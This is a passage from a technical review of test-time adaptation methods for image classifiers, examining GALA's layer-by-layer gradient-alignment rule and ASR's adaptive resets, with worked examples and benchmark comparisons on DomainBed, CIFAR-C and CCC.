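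The rule also doesn't limit how far a layer can move from its starting point. A layer whose updates all equal (1, 0) scores 1 every time and can move 20 units in every window (the 20 steps between anchor resets) until the stream ends. With α at 0.99, averaging with the source weights, as ROID does, would keep the same layer within 99 units of its starting point. GALA relies entirely on the updates ceasing to point the same way before the layer has moved too far. If they don't, only resetting the weights, not moving the anchor, can bring the layer back.

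### The algorithm and its printed version

In the version that Sahoo and colleagues used for their main results, GALA works as follows:

1. Store the source weights as the anchor.
2. For each new batch, compute the proposed update for every layer.
3. If this is the first step of a window, update all the layers.
4. Otherwise, compute every layer's score and find the highest. If it is above 0.75, update that layer and leave the others unchanged. If it isn't, change nothing.
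5. Predict the labels of the batch with the resulting weights.
6. After every 20th step, move the anchor to the current weights.

The first step needs separate treatment because every layer scores exactly 1, so the rule can't pick a best layer. Sahoo and colleagues also scale the updates in the first few steps of each window, because early displacement doesn't reliably show the right direction. They don't specify the scaling factor or the number of steps. The factor matters because when a layer has moved only a tenth of an ordinary step, an update perpendicular to that movement still scores 0.995. Nearly every layer then passes, and small differences in how far each has moved can decide which one adapts.

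Updating only the best layer at each step greatly reduces the number of layer updates. Over 20 steps in a 20-layer network, full adaptation makes 400 layer updates, while GALA makes at most 20 + 19 = 39. The rule also tends to spread updates across the network. With c = 0.5, a layer scores 0.87 after one earlier update and 0.82 after two, so if two layers are equally consistent, the rule picks the one that has moved less.

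The pseudocode in the appendix differs from this description by making a separate decision for each layer and updating every layer above the threshold, not only the best one. According to the appendix text, however, the main comparisons use only the best layer because updating several at once worked less well.

The other difference looks like a mistake. With a window of s steps, the pseudocode calculates

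r = ⌊(i − 1)/s⌋

and moves the anchor if i = r·s. The brackets mean rounding down, so r·s can never be more than i − 1 and therefore can never equal i. At step 20, for example, r is 0 and r·s is 0. At step 21, r is 1 and r·s is 20. A program that followed the pseudocode exactly would keep the source weights as the anchor forever. Testing whether i is a multiple of s would fix it. The code behind the experiments presumably did move the anchor, since runs with and without anchor resets gave different results.

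Someone who reproduced the method from the pseudocode would get a rule that updates more layers at a time and can't recover from a change of direction.

### Consistent gradients that are consistently wrong

GALA assumes that a layer is learning something useful when its updates agree. But consistent mistakes also produce gradients that agree, a weakness GALA shares with AutoSNR.

Suppose the earlier dog-or-horse classifier, with logit z = w·x, receives a stream of only horse sketches and labels them all "dog" with a probability of about 0.60. Each image's feature vector has length 1, and any two of these vectors have a dot product of 0.8. An entropy step moves w along the current image's feature vector, so any two updates have a cosine of 0.8. The formula above gives a score of 0.95 for the second update and 0.90 for the twentieth. GALA applies all of them, and the model assigns an increasingly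 high probability to the wrong label.

If the sketches showed dogs, the updates would be useful, but every score would be the same.

Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, describe how a real shift could produce this situation. They argue that a shift can push the features of one class across the decision boundary, into the region of another class. Images with similar features get similar entropy gradients, so adaptation pulls the whole group further into the wrong class. They compared the share of images that a ResNet-50 assigned to a class before and after entropy minimization:

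| Test images | Class | True share | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, heaviest fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |
| Breast tissue, hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Breast tissue, hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |

Both tissue tests used a model trained on images from hospital 2. At hospital 5, where the model's predictions were already heavily skewed, entropy minimization made it miss every tumor. At hospital 4, the same loss nearly removed a smaller skew. Nielen and colleagues conclude that skewed predictions are the root cause of collapse. These examples show that the skew can come before collapse, but they don't rule out that another effect of the shift causes both the skew and the collapse.

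The fog example suggests why a rule based on agreement might even favor the harmful direction. In a batch of 64 images, about 16 would be predicted geysers, and the other 48 could fall in any of the other 999 classes. The push towards "geyser" would recur in every batch, while many of the other pushes would vary with the images. Nielen and colleagues didn't use GALA or measure how well each layer's updates agreed, so this is a hypothesis. It would be easy to test by recording GALA's scores during such a run.

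A small linear network in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019) gives a concrete example of an update that can help or harm. The network has a main task and a second task that needs no human labels. Both use the same weight matrix A, followed by fixed output weights v for the main task and w for the second. Let e_m and e_s be the errors (target minus output) on the two tasks for an input x. A gradient step on the second task, with learning rate η, changes the main error to

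e_m − η·e_s·(v·w)·‖x‖².

A small step therefore reduces the main error only if e_m·e_s·(v·w) is positive, meaning that the gradients of the two tasks don't conflict. With e_m = 1, e_s = 0.5, η = 1, ‖x‖ = 1 and v·w = 0.4, the main error falls from 1 to 0.8. If v·w is −0.4 instead, the main error rises to 1.2. In both cases, repeated small steps on this input all move A in the same direction, so GALA would give each step a score of 1.

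*On the Interaction Between Model Compression and Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) measures this kind of conflict directly in compressed networks, which have had part of their structure removed to save memory and computation. It adds up the gradients of an unsupervised loss, based on SAR's, over a set of test images and compares the sum with the one that true labels would give. The cosine between the two sums fell below zero as compression increased. It was lowest, and strongly negative, at 70% to 80% sparsity, roughly the share of the network removed. The unsupervised loss also produced large updates in these networks, which suggests that the individual gradients didn't cancel out and so probably pointed in similar, wrong directions. Lighter compression didn't produce this reversal. The paper measures the gradients before adaptation starts, so it doesn't show how often they turn harmful later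 in a stream.

Even when the general direction is reasonable, agreement also doesn't fully determine accuracy. In the five runs by Shamsi and colleagues, whose accuracy differed by up to 12 points, the final weights were all about 0.92 from the source weights and on average 0.51 from each other. At these distances, the displacements of two runs from the source are about 32° apart (a cosine of about 0.85), which is less than the 41° that GALA allows between an update and a layer's overall movement. The comparison is loose because it uses final positions rather than single updates, but it suggests that directions close enough to satisfy the rule can still lead to quite different accuracy.

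How often GALA reinforces consistent mistakes should depend on the loss. Entropy minimization and pseudo-labels do nothing to counter these mistakes, but SHOT's loss includes a diversity term. If a quarter of all predictions were "geyser", this term would push some of them towards other classes. But if a layer had already moved a few steps in the wrong direction, the correction would point against its displacement, and GALA would block the correction until the anchor moved.

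## What do the experiments on the layer-by-layer rule show?

Updates that agree with each other can still be wrong, so only experiments can show how often GALA's rule helps. Sahoo and colleagues tested it on DomainBed and the CIFAR corruption sets.

### Accuracy on DomainBed

The DomainBed experiments used two networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and two losses, pseudo-labels and SHOT. Sahoo and colleagues ran all four combinations on the sixteen shifts with three random seeds, and each seed split the images differently. They compared GALA with the frozen model, with adapting all layers, and with AutoRGN and AutoSNR, the two scores that Lee and colleagues had designed for fine-tuning with labels. These are accuracies averaged over the four combinations of network and loss:

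| Dataset | Frozen | All layers | AutoSNR | AutoRGN | GALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 81.9% | 83.2% | 83.2% | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| VLCS | 75.5% | 66.3% | 66.6% | 72.0% | 76.3% |
| TerraIncognita | 43.5% | 36.7% | 37.0% | 41.1% | 45.6% |
| Office-Home | 64.6% | 63.0% | 63.0% | 65.1% | 65.4% |
| Average | 66.4% | 62.3% | 62.5% | 65.7% | 68.0% |

On average, GALA scored 1.6 points higher than the frozen model and 5.6 points higher than adapting all layers. It beat the frozen model in 15 of the 16 combinations of dataset, network and loss. The exception was SHOT with a ResNet-50 on TerraIncognita, where GALA scored 45.94% and the frozen model 46.14%. On PACS, AutoRGN beat GALA in three of the four combinations of network and loss, each by about 0.2 points.

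More than 80% of GALA's advantage over adapting all layers comes from VLCS and TerraIncognita, where adapting all layers was much worse than not adapting. On VLCS, GALA did little more than avoid this damage. Sahoo and colleagues describe both datasets as having small shifts and suggest that the other methods adapted too much. Calling the shift small is odd for TerraIncognita, where the frozen models labeled fewer than half the images correctly.

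Some of the gains over the frozen model are small compared with the variation between seeds. On VLCS, the gains range from 0.3 to 1.1 points, while the standard deviation of GALA's accuracy is 1.0 to 1.6 points. The gains with a ResNet-18 and pseudo-labels are clearer, at 2.6 points on PACS and 3.4 on TerraIncognita. A gain in 15 of 16 results is unlikely to be pure chance, although results that share a source model aren't independent.

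Every competing method in the DomainBed comparison adapts either all layers or some selected layers. The comparison leaves out EATA, SAR and CoTTA, so it can't show whether choosing layers works better than filtering samples or restoring weights.

### A threshold that rarely mattered

GALA's average accuracy on DomainBed barely changed when Sahoo and colleagues varied its threshold. It was 68.57% at both 0.5 and the usual 0.75, and 68.60% at 0.99. A threshold of 0.99 should block far more updates than 0.5, since it allows an angle of only 8° rather than 60°.

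With a ResNet-50, thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.99 all gave the same accuracy to two decimal places, for both losses. With a ResNet-18, 0.5 and 0.75 gave the same results, and 0.99 changed them by less than 0.2 points. If a stricter threshold had blocked even a few more updates, the weights would have ended up different, and the accuracy would probably have changed a little. The best layer's score must therefore have been above 0.99 almost every time.

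A layer can score that high in two ways. Its gradients can be almost parallel, since its second update needs a cosine of about 0.96 with the first to reach 0.99 (if the two have the same length). Or the layer can have barely moved, as after the scaled-down updates at the start of each window. After the first step, a window has room for only 19 more updates, each to a single layer, and a ResNet-50 has more than 19 layers. If the scaling is strong, there is therefore always a layer that has barely moved, which the rule can pick. A ResNet-18 has fewer layers, which would explain why the strictest threshold had a slight effect there.

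Sahoo and colleagues don't report how often GALA blocked every layer, so this explanation is a guess. Under either explanation, though, GALA almost never stopped the whole model in these runs and instead worked as a rule for picking one layer at each step.

### One layer or several

The threshold does matter in a version of GALA that updates every layer scoring above it. Sahoo and colleagues compared this version with ones that update only the best layer or only the best block. The table shows these results, which come from one seed, alongside three-seed averages for the frozen model and for adapting all layers.

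| Network and loss | Frozen | All layers | Every layer above the threshold | Best block | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, pseudo-labels | 64.8% | 60.8% | 63.1% | 66.2% | 66.3% |
| ResNet-18, SHOT | 64.8% | 61.6% | 65.4% | 65.8% | 66.8% |
| ResNet-50, pseudo-labels | 67.9% | 63.9% | 69.1% | 70.2% | 71.1% |
| ResNet-50, SHOT | 67.9% | 63.0% | 68.3% | 68.4% | 70.1% |
| Average | 66.4% | 62.3% | 66.5% | 67.6% | 68.6% |

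Stopping each layer separately raised the average by about 4 points over adapting everything, but only to the level of the frozen model. Updating one layer at a time added another 2 points, which is nearly all of GALA's advantage over not adapting. The seed may have been slightly favorable, since GALA's average here is 0.6 points higher than in the three-seed test. If the frozen model also did better on that seed, updating every layer above the threshold may have been slightly worse than not adapting.

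Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the score can identify the best layer to adapt but does poorly at identifying the best set of layers. Another possible explanation is that updating one layer at a time changes the network less. Two further experiments would help separate these explanations. One would update a random layer at each step, and the other would update all layers with a learning rate perhaps ten times lower.

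The second experiment matters because the learning rates may have been too high for adapting all layers. Sahoo and colleagues report each method's best result from a range of settings, yet adapting all layers still scored 9 points below the frozen model on VLCS. The range probably didn't include a low enough learning rate, since a small enough one would hardly move the weights and should keep accuracy close to the frozen model's. Recomputed batch statistics could lower accuracy even with no change to the weights, but they would presumably have lowered GALA's accuracy too.

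### Stopping and choosing, tested separately

In the 2024 version of the study, Sahoo and colleagues tested stopping separately from the choice of layers. They compared the cosine rule with ordinary early stopping based on a labeled validation set, using the hard DomainBed shifts and a single seed.

When all layers adapted, using the validation set to decide when to stop raised accuracy from 42.30% to 54.86%. Adapting one random block without any stopping did almost as well, at 53.88%. Combining the two gave 55.61%. Either measure alone therefore prevented most of the accuracy loss, and adding the other gained less than 2 points. Both may work by limiting how much the network changes, which would explain these results.

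When the cosine rule replaced the validation set, the random block reached 55.11%. The cosine rule gained 1.2 points without labels, about 70% of the 1.7 points gained with the validation set. With one seed, differences this small could be due to chance.

A perfect stopping rule could never do worse than the frozen model, because it could stop before the first update. The frozen model's accuracy on these shifts was probably about 58% to 60%, according to the earlier rough estimate from the full datasets. If that is right, adaptation ran too long even when the validation set was used to decide when to stop.

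### Why did the baseline change?

The result for adapting all layers on the hard shifts rose from 42.30% in 2024 to 53.6% in 2025. Sahoo and colleagues don't explain the difference. Easier images or a better source model are unlikely to be the reason, because the result for a random block hardly changed (53.88% to 53.1%).

A change in settings seems more likely. In the 2024 version, Sahoo and colleagues chose the settings on the hard shifts separately for each block. A learning rate that suits one block may be too high when all four change together. In the 2025 version, they used the tuning procedure from the main DomainBed experiments, which may have given a better rate for adapting all blocks.

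The baseline affects the conclusion. Adapting a random block gains more than 11 points over the 42.30% baseline, so limiting adaptation to one block seems to explain most of the benefit. But it gains nothing over the 53.6% baseline, where any improvement has to come from which block adapts and when.

### Accuracy and forgetting on the hard shifts

In the 2025 version, GALA chose which of a ResNet-18's four blocks to adapt and averaged 59.4% accuracy on the hard shifts. This is about halfway between the accuracy from adapting all blocks and the 64.1% from adapting the best block in hindsight. On held-out target images, GALA's final weights scored 58.0%, nearly matching the model's accuracy during the stream.

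Accuracy on source data fell by 9.3 points with GALA, compared with 31.3 points when all blocks adapted. Most of this improvement doesn't depend on the alignment score, because choosing a random block at every step already reduced the drop to 13.1 points. The score seems to matter more for accuracy during adaptation and on held-out images, where GALA beat the random choice by 6.3 and 8.9 points respectively.

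This is the best evidence that alignment is a useful guide, but GALA differs from the random method in two ways, because it picks a particular block and can skip a step. With only four blocks in a window of 20 steps, the rule soon runs out of blocks that have barely moved, so the threshold probably prevented more updates here than in the main experiments. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that GALA may have prevented some useful updates, which would explain why it forgot less than the best block but was less accurate. Making the random method skip steps at the same rate would show how much of the improvement comes from the choice of block.

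They also compared how often GALA chose each block with how accurate the model was when that block adapted alone. For four blocks with no ties, the Spearman correlation between two rankings is

ρ = 1 − Σd²/10,

where d is the difference between a block's two ranks. Swapping two neighboring blocks gives Σd² = 2 and ρ = 0.8. The average correlation was 0.76, so GALA's ranking was usually close to the ranking by accuracy. But the same 0.8 could mean that GALA swapped the two worst blocks, which would matter little, or that it preferred the second-best block to the best.

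GALA's 59.4% also falls within the range estimated for the frozen model, so GALA may have gained little or nothing here. The frozen model has no forgetting.

### Fifteen corruptions in a row

For the continual test, Sahoo and colleagues ran all 15 corruptions at the highest severity without restoring the model. They used a WideResNet-28 on CIFAR-10-C and a ResNeXt-29 on CIFAR-100-C, the same networks that Wang and colleagues used to test CoTTA. The results table reports error rates, although its caption calls them accuracies. The frozen model's values, 43.5 and 46.4, match the error rates that Wang and colleagues measured, and the table's arrows show that lower is better.

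This table combines the error rates from both studies:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| No-adaptation baseline | 43.5% | 46.4% |
| All layers, pseudo-labels | 88.7% | 98.6% |
| All layers, SHOT | 89.3% | 97.3% |
| GALA, pseudo-labels | 28.7% | 33.7% |
| GALA, SHOT | 20.5% | 32.9% |
| Recomputed statistics only | 20.4% | 35.4% |
| Pseudo-labels, normalization layers only | 19.8% | 46.2% |
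| CoTTA | 16.2% | 32.5% |

GALA's error rates were about 65 points lower on average than those for adapting all layers, but that baseline had failed completely. A model that always gives the same answer has an error rate of 90% with ten equally common classes and 99% with a hundred. The baseline also failed early. With pseudo-labels on CIFAR-10-C, its error rates for the 15 corruptions had a standard deviation of only 1.2 points, so all of them, including the first, must have been at least about 84%.

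The learning rate may again explain the result. Sahoo and colleagues took their settings from the CoTTA experiments, including a learning rate of 0.001 with the Adam optimizer. Pseudo-labels and SHOT lack CoTTA's slowly updated teacher and random restoration, so the same rate may be far too high for them when every layer adapts.

The recomputed statistics are a harder baseline for GALA to beat. On CIFAR-10-C, they alone gave an error rate of 20.4%, almost the same as GALA with SHOT, while GALA with pseudo-labels was 8 points worse. Sahoo and colleagues don't say whether their models recompute the statistics on each batch. If they do, as is usual in this setup, the gradient steps with SHOT added nothing on average, and the steps with pseudo-labels increased the error. On CIFAR-100-C, GALA beat the recomputed statistics by 1.7 points with pseudo-labels and 2.5 with SHOT, so the weight updates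 probably helped.

Applying pseudo-labels only to the normalization layers produced the opposite pattern. It worked well on CIFAR-10-C, but on CIFAR-100-C the error rate rose from 38.1% on the first corruption to 64.5% on the last. GALA averaged 33.7% error on CIFAR-100-C, which suggests that it prevented such a rise.

In the comparison discussed earlier, always adapting only the first block gave error rates of 18.6% and 32.0%, slightly lower than GALA's on both datasets. Those runs may have used a different loss, so they don't show that the first block is a better choice than the layers GALA picks. But the results on these corruptions provide no evidence that layers need to be chosen during the stream.

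### Does moving the anchor help?

Average accuracy on DomainBed was 68.46% when the anchor moved every 5 steps, 68.57% with the usual 20 and 68.37% when it never moved. Differences this small from a single seed don't show that one window is better than another. A lasting change of direction may also be less useful when a model faces only one shift.

In the continual test, moving the anchor raised average accuracy from 69.9% to 71.1%. With SHOT, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 79.5% on CIFAR-10-C and from 64.9% to 67.1% on CIFAR-100-C. Sahoo and colleagues found no benefit with pseudo-labels on CIFAR-10-C, and their averages over both datasets imply that anchor resets slightly lowered accuracy with pseudo-labels.

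The difference between the losses may come from SHOT's diversity term, whose corrections can take effect once the anchor has moved. Pseudo-labels provide no such correction, so moving the anchor is less useful with them and can let in more errors.

### Single images and running time

*In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) tested Tent with different batch sizes. On most corruptions, performance differed greatly between batches of 1 and 16 images, but much less between 16 and 128. These tests used layer normalization, so noisy gradients are a more likely cause than poor batch statistics.

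With one image at a time on DomainBed, adapting all layers averaged only 33.5% accuracy, while GALA averaged 67.3%. However, the frozen model averaged 66.4% in the main experiments, so most of GALA's advantage again comes from avoiding a failure. The result also depended on the network:

| Network | Frozen | GALA, pseudo-labels | GALA, SHOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 64.8% | 64.1% | 64.3% |
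| ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 70.5% | 70.2% |

With a ResNet-18, GALA fell just below the frozen model. With a ResNet-50, it kept a gain of more than 2 points, close to its result with larger batches. The GALA results come from one seed, while the frozen results are averages over three.

GALA saves little computation because it still needs a gradient for every layer. Calculating the scores takes only a few multiplications per weight, much less work than calculating the gradients. GALA also has to store the anchor, a second copy of the weights. In the 2024 test, the options that Sahoo and colleagues compared took between 198 and 321 seconds to run.

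Whether such a difference matters depends on how fast the data arrive. *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation* proposes evaluating methods on a data stream with a constant speed, so that slow adaptation counts against a method. Under this protocol, SHOT beat SAR, although SAR is three years newer and did better in standard tests. GALA's published accuracies don't include this penalty.

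### Settings chosen with test labels

For the DomainBed comparison, Sahoo and colleagues tried a range of settings and reported the best result for each method. According to the 2024 version, they chose the settings using all the test samples. GALA runs without labels, but choosing settings such as its learning rate required labels.

They took this procedure from *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which compared nine algorithms on a common benchmark. Giving every method its best settings shows what each can achieve and keeps a poor choice of learning rate from deciding the comparison. Even with the best settings, Zhao and colleagues found no method that could handle every common type of shift.

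The procedure is less fair to the frozen model, which has no settings to tune. Suppose a method has eight settings, all with the same true accuracy as the frozen model, and the measured results vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the best of the eight will appear about 1.4 points better than the frozen model. If an experimenter picks the best setting separately for each dataset, averaging over the datasets doesn't remove this bias. GALA's average gain on DomainBed was 1.6 points, but its true gain could be smaller. The size of the bias depends on how many settings the sweep covered and how it grouped the results.

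GALA's own window and threshold are less of a concern, because Sahoo and colleagues used the same values throughout and changing them had little effect on the DomainBed results. The continual test is also less open to this objection, because its settings came from earlier work.

Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, measured what happens when an operator has to choose settings without test labels. They ran seven methods on five datasets. For most of the methods, they tried at least eight combinations of learning rate and momentum (how much of the previous steps carries over to the next one). They then chose between the combinations in several ways. These are accuracies for four of the methods on CIFAR-100-C, where the frozen model scored 53.6%:

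| Basis for choosing the settings | Tent | EATA | SAR | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test labels | 60.2% | 62.4% | 60.0% | 61.3% |
| 100 labeled test images | 59.2% | 62.0% | 59.3% | 60.9% |
| Accuracy on source images | 59.9% | 61.8% | 59.5% | 60.7% |
| Accuracy on another shifted dataset | 59.6% | 61.9% | 45.7% | 61.1% |
| Agreement between altered copies | 59.6% | 58.6% | 48.8% | 59.3% |
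| Lowest entropy | 5.3% | 21.0% | 11.7% | 61.0% |

Choosing the settings with the lowest entropy worked very badly for Tent, EATA and SAR, because a collapsed model can be very confident. MEMO was safe under every rule in the table. It restores the source weights after each image, so damage from a bad setting doesn't carry over to the next one.

Source accuracy worked well for choosing settings here, though it is a poor estimate of accuracy on a shifted stream. The choice only requires ranking the settings roughly correctly, and a setting that destroys the model usually lowers accuracy on source images too.

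The ranking of methods also changed with the rule. When Cygert and colleagues used all the test labels, EATA ranked second across the five datasets and Tent ranked sixth. Under four of the five rules that didn't use test labels, Tent ranked above EATA. None of those five rules consistently matched the results from using all the labels. The most reliable rules used source data or a small number of labeled test images.

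Cygert and colleagues didn't test GALA, so its sensitivity to tuning remains uncertain. Updating only one layer at a time may make a high learning rate less harmful, which would be an advantage in practice. To check this, researchers could plot accuracy against the learning rate for GALA and for adapting all layers. They could also choose the rate on one set of shifts and test it on another. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) similarly recommends tuning on a held-out group of ImageNet-C corruptions and keeping those settings for other datasets. It also reports that very simple methods can match sophisticated ones when both are properly tuned.

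### Other kinds of network

Sahoo and colleagues tested GALA on four convolutional networks. The score can be calculated for any network with layers, but its benefits may not carry over to transformers. According to *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, adapting only the scale and offset in batch normalization works best for convolutional networks, while adapting all the weights works best for vision transformers. Changing only one layer per step might therefore hinder a transformer's adaptation more than it helps.

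Wang and colleagues tested CoTTA on a transformer that labels every pixel of a street scene, using a stream that cycles through fog, night, rain and snow ten times. Recomputing the normalization statistics had more than halved the error on CIFAR-10-C, but on this network, which has only one batch normalization layer, it lowered the score (the average overlap between predicted and true regions) from 56.7% to 52.0%. CoTTA, which adapted all the weights, raised the score from 56.7% to 58.6% and scored about as well in the tenth round as in the first. Testing GALA on this stream would show whether updating one layer at a time can achieve a similar gain without recomputing the statistics.

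## When should layers be reset instead of merely stopped?

Stopping a layer prevents further changes but leaves the earlier ones in place. Suppose a layer has moved 10 units from its source weights, and the first 6 helped but the last 4 did harm. If GALA blocks every later update, the layer stays 10 units away and the damage remains. Moving the anchor doesn't help, because that only changes the point from which GALA measures displacement. A weight reset returns the layer to its source values, which undoes both the harmful and the useful changes.

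On a short stream, a reset may have little damage to undo. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) ran recomputed statistics, Tent and EATA on 256 batches of CIFAR-10-C without restoring the weights. Gaussian noise appeared twice, with 160 batches of other corruptions in between. Tent scored 74.4% the first time and 76.4% the second, and none of the methods collapsed. A reset in between would probably have lost that gain. Runs in the CCC benchmark are more than 400 times as long, and most methods need some way to undo their mistakes there.

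### Restoring the whole model on a timer

Press and colleagues introduced RDumb along with CCC in 2023. It uses ETA's filtered entropy loss and restores all the adapted weights every 1,000 steps. They chose this interval by running ETA on four corruptions held out of the main tests. Accuracy was 42.1% with resets every 125 steps, 46.7% with resets every 1,000 and 46.4% with resets every 2,000, so the exact interval hardly mattered once it was long enough.

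The timer works because ETA peaks after about 200 steps and then declines slowly, so accuracy stays near its peak for most of each interval. With a ViT on CCC-Medium, RDumb beat the frozen model by about 8 points, while EATA fell below it. But a model can still degrade within the 1,000 steps between resets. With a Swin transformer on CCC-Hard, RDumb scored 8.0%, below the frozen model's 9.3%.

*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) compares accuracy on CCC-Hard over the ten batches before and the ten batches after each of RDumb's resets. About 60% of the resets raised accuracy, by 4.3 points on average, while the other 40% lowered it by an average of 11.6 points. After a drop, the model took an average of 214 batches to recover. If it recovers at a steady rate, a reset that causes such a drop lowers accuracy by about 1.2 points averaged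 over the next 1,000 batches. The reset is still worthwhile if the model would have lost more than that without it.

A timer triggers resets regardless of how well the model is performing. *Effective Restoration of Source Knowledge in Continual Test Time Adaptation* (2023) instead proposes restoring the source weights when a domain change is detected. On CCC, however, each corruption fades gradually into the next, so there is no clear moment to detect. A model can also start to fail while the type of shift stays the same.

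### How ASR decides when to reset

Lim and colleagues propose Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR), which they add to existing methods such as ETA and ROID. When predictions concentrate on a few classes, ASR restores some or all of the layers, starting from the output end.

ASR measures prediction concentration by averaging the class scores z(x) over a batch and then applying the softmax:

p̂ = softmax(average of z(x)), K_t = Σ_k p̂_k log p̂_k.

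K_t is lowest when p̂ is spread evenly over the classes and rises to 0 when all the probability is on one class. With 1,000 classes, K_t ranges from −6.91 to 0. SHOT's diversity term has the same form, but SHOT averages the probabilities rather than the scores.

Averaging logits before converting them to probabilities makes the measure more sensitive to very confident predictions, which Lim and colleagues regard as the main cause of collapse. In the two-class example, suppose one image has a logit of 8 for "dog" and another has a logit of −1. Their average probability is 0.63, but their average logit is 3.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.97. When Lim and colleagues averaged probabilities instead, accuracy on CCC-Hard was only 0.69%.

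With ETA on CCC-Hard, concentration and accuracy had a correlation of 0.88, presumably in magnitude, since concentration should rise as accuracy falls. This makes concentration a useful warning sign, but it leaves open how high is too high. ASR compares each new value with a moving average of the earlier ones,

K̄_t = μK̄_(t−1) + (1 − μ)K_t,

and resets as soon as K_t > K̄_(t−1). After a reset, the average returns to its starting value of −log(0.5·C), where C is the number of classes. For 1,000 classes this is −6.21, high enough to give the model some time to adapt before the next reset.

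The speed of the average depends on the shift. Let φ be the share of images in a batch for which the adapted model and the source model predict different classes. ASR then sets

μ = 1 − 0.15(1 − φ).

If the models disagree on 90% of the images, μ is 0.985. More disagreement makes the average move more slowly, because Lim and colleagues expect K_t to be less reliable under a severe shift.

ASR updates the average only when K_t is no higher than the average, so the average can never rise between resets, and even a healthy model will eventually trigger one. The paper doesn't discuss this consequence. Suppose K_t stays around −6.80 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and μ is 0.995. If the average starts 0.59 above K_t, the gap shrinks to 0.04 after about 540 steps, and an ordinary fluctuation can then cross it. ASR therefore works partly as a timer, with an interval that depends on μ and on how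 steady the predictions are.

### How ASR decides what to reset

The share of layers that ASR restores grows with the amount by which concentration exceeds its average:

r_t = r_0 + λ(K_t − K̄_(t−1)), up to a maximum of 1.

For a ResNet-50, the minimum share r_0 is 0.5 and λ is 20. The method restores the last 70% of the layers when the excess is 0.01, and all of them when it is 0.025 or more. In a network with 15 layers, the minimum share is the last eight layers.

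ASR resets layers starting from the output end, on the theory that wrong labels damage those layers first. The evidence comes from ordinary supervised training. In *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with some deliberately wrong labels. To measure the harm to a given layer, they kept it and all earlier layers, replaced the rest with fresh ones, and trained those on correct labels. Later layers reached their best performance after fewer epochs and then got worse more sharply.

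Bai and colleagues used this result to stop training different parts of a network at different times. They trained the earlier layers for 25 epochs, the last block for 7 and the final layer for 5. With 50% random label noise, test accuracy was 75.9%, compared with 70.8% when they stopped training the whole network at once.

Their test makes early layers look less damaged than late ones, though, because the layers retrained on correct labels can make up for some of the damage. They retrained half the network to check the ninth layer, but only one layer to check the seventeenth.

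Test-time adaptation also differs from this experiment in that the source model starts well trained and the wrong labels are its own predictions, which can be consistent rather than random. ETA and ROID change only the normalization parameters, about 53,000 of a ResNet-50's 25.5 million parameters, so they can't damage the final classifier. The weight growth that Press and colleagues saw in ETA affected every layer but became visible only after the collapse, so it doesn't show where the damage began.

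Surgical fine-tuning found that the first layers are the most useful to adapt for image corruptions. If that holds here, ASR may also help because it resets layers from the output end and so keeps the useful changes in the early layers, wherever the damage starts. Lim and colleagues always counted layers from the output end in their comparisons. Resetting the half nearest the input at the same moments would show whether the direction matters.

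### Recovering lost knowledge

ASR also tries to restore some of what a reset removes. It adds a penalty to the loss of the underlying method,

5φ² Σ_j F̄_j(θ_j − θ̄_j)²,

where θ̄_j is an average of the values that parameter j had earlier in the stream, and F̄_j is its average Fisher information. EATA has a similar penalty, but it pulls important parameters towards their source values. ASR pulls them towards their earlier adapted values, and pulls harder when the adapted and source models disagree more.

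The weights just before a reset are the most likely to be damaged, so ASR counts every step since the last reset equally, then adds the result to a longer-term average. In a test that repeated four corruptions 20 times, ROID with ASR reached 43.0% accuracy on the last visit, compared with 41.2% without the penalty.

In the published formulas, the long-term average starts at zero and each reset replaces only 10% of it, so the penalty would at first pull parameters towards zero. For example, a parameter that stays near 1 would have a target of 0.1 after the first reset and 0.65 after the tenth. The importance scores also start at zero, which weakens this pull, and the code may correct for it.

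### Results on CCC

Lim and colleagues ran all the methods in the same code base. These are ResNet-50 accuracies, averaged over the nine runs at each level of difficulty. "Auto-weighting" is Park and colleagues' layer-wise method.

| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-adaptation baseline | 33.89% | 16.87% | 1.27% |
| ETA | 43.24% | 19.03% | 0.32% |
| ETA with RDumb | 49.47% | 39.42% | 9.77% |
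| ETA with ASR | 51.20% | 41.88% | 17.10% |
| ROID | 49.88% | 40.47% | 12.48% |
| ROID with RDumb | 49.69% | 40.05% | 15.41% |
| ROID with ASR | 51.41% | 42.80% | 22.21% |
| CoTTA | 17.50% | 9.83% | 1.52% |
| SAR | 37.94% | 22.25% | 2.03% |
| PeTTA | 36.89% | 22.64% | 6.00% |
| Auto-weighting | 2.82% | 1.30% | 0.23% |
| PALM | 1.56% | 0.74% | 0.13% |

Lim and colleagues report a 44% relative improvement over the state of the art on CCC-Hard. Accuracy rises by 6.8 percentage points, from 15.41% to 22.21%, so the best model still gets almost four in five images wrong. At the two easier levels, ASR improves ROID by only 1.5 to 2.3 points.

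Press and colleagues tested a model that only recomputed its batch statistics, and it scored 6.8% on CCC-Hard. Relative to that baseline, the gradient steps add about 3 points in ETA with RDumb and about 10 in ETA with ASR.

Methods without resets gave very different results in the two studies. Lim and colleagues measured 0.82% accuracy for EATA on CCC-Hard, while Press and colleagues measured 8.7%. For ETA with RDumb, the two studies agreed to within about half a percentage point at every difficulty level. Small differences in code or settings may affect whether and when a model collapses, and frequent resets limit how far such differences can grow.

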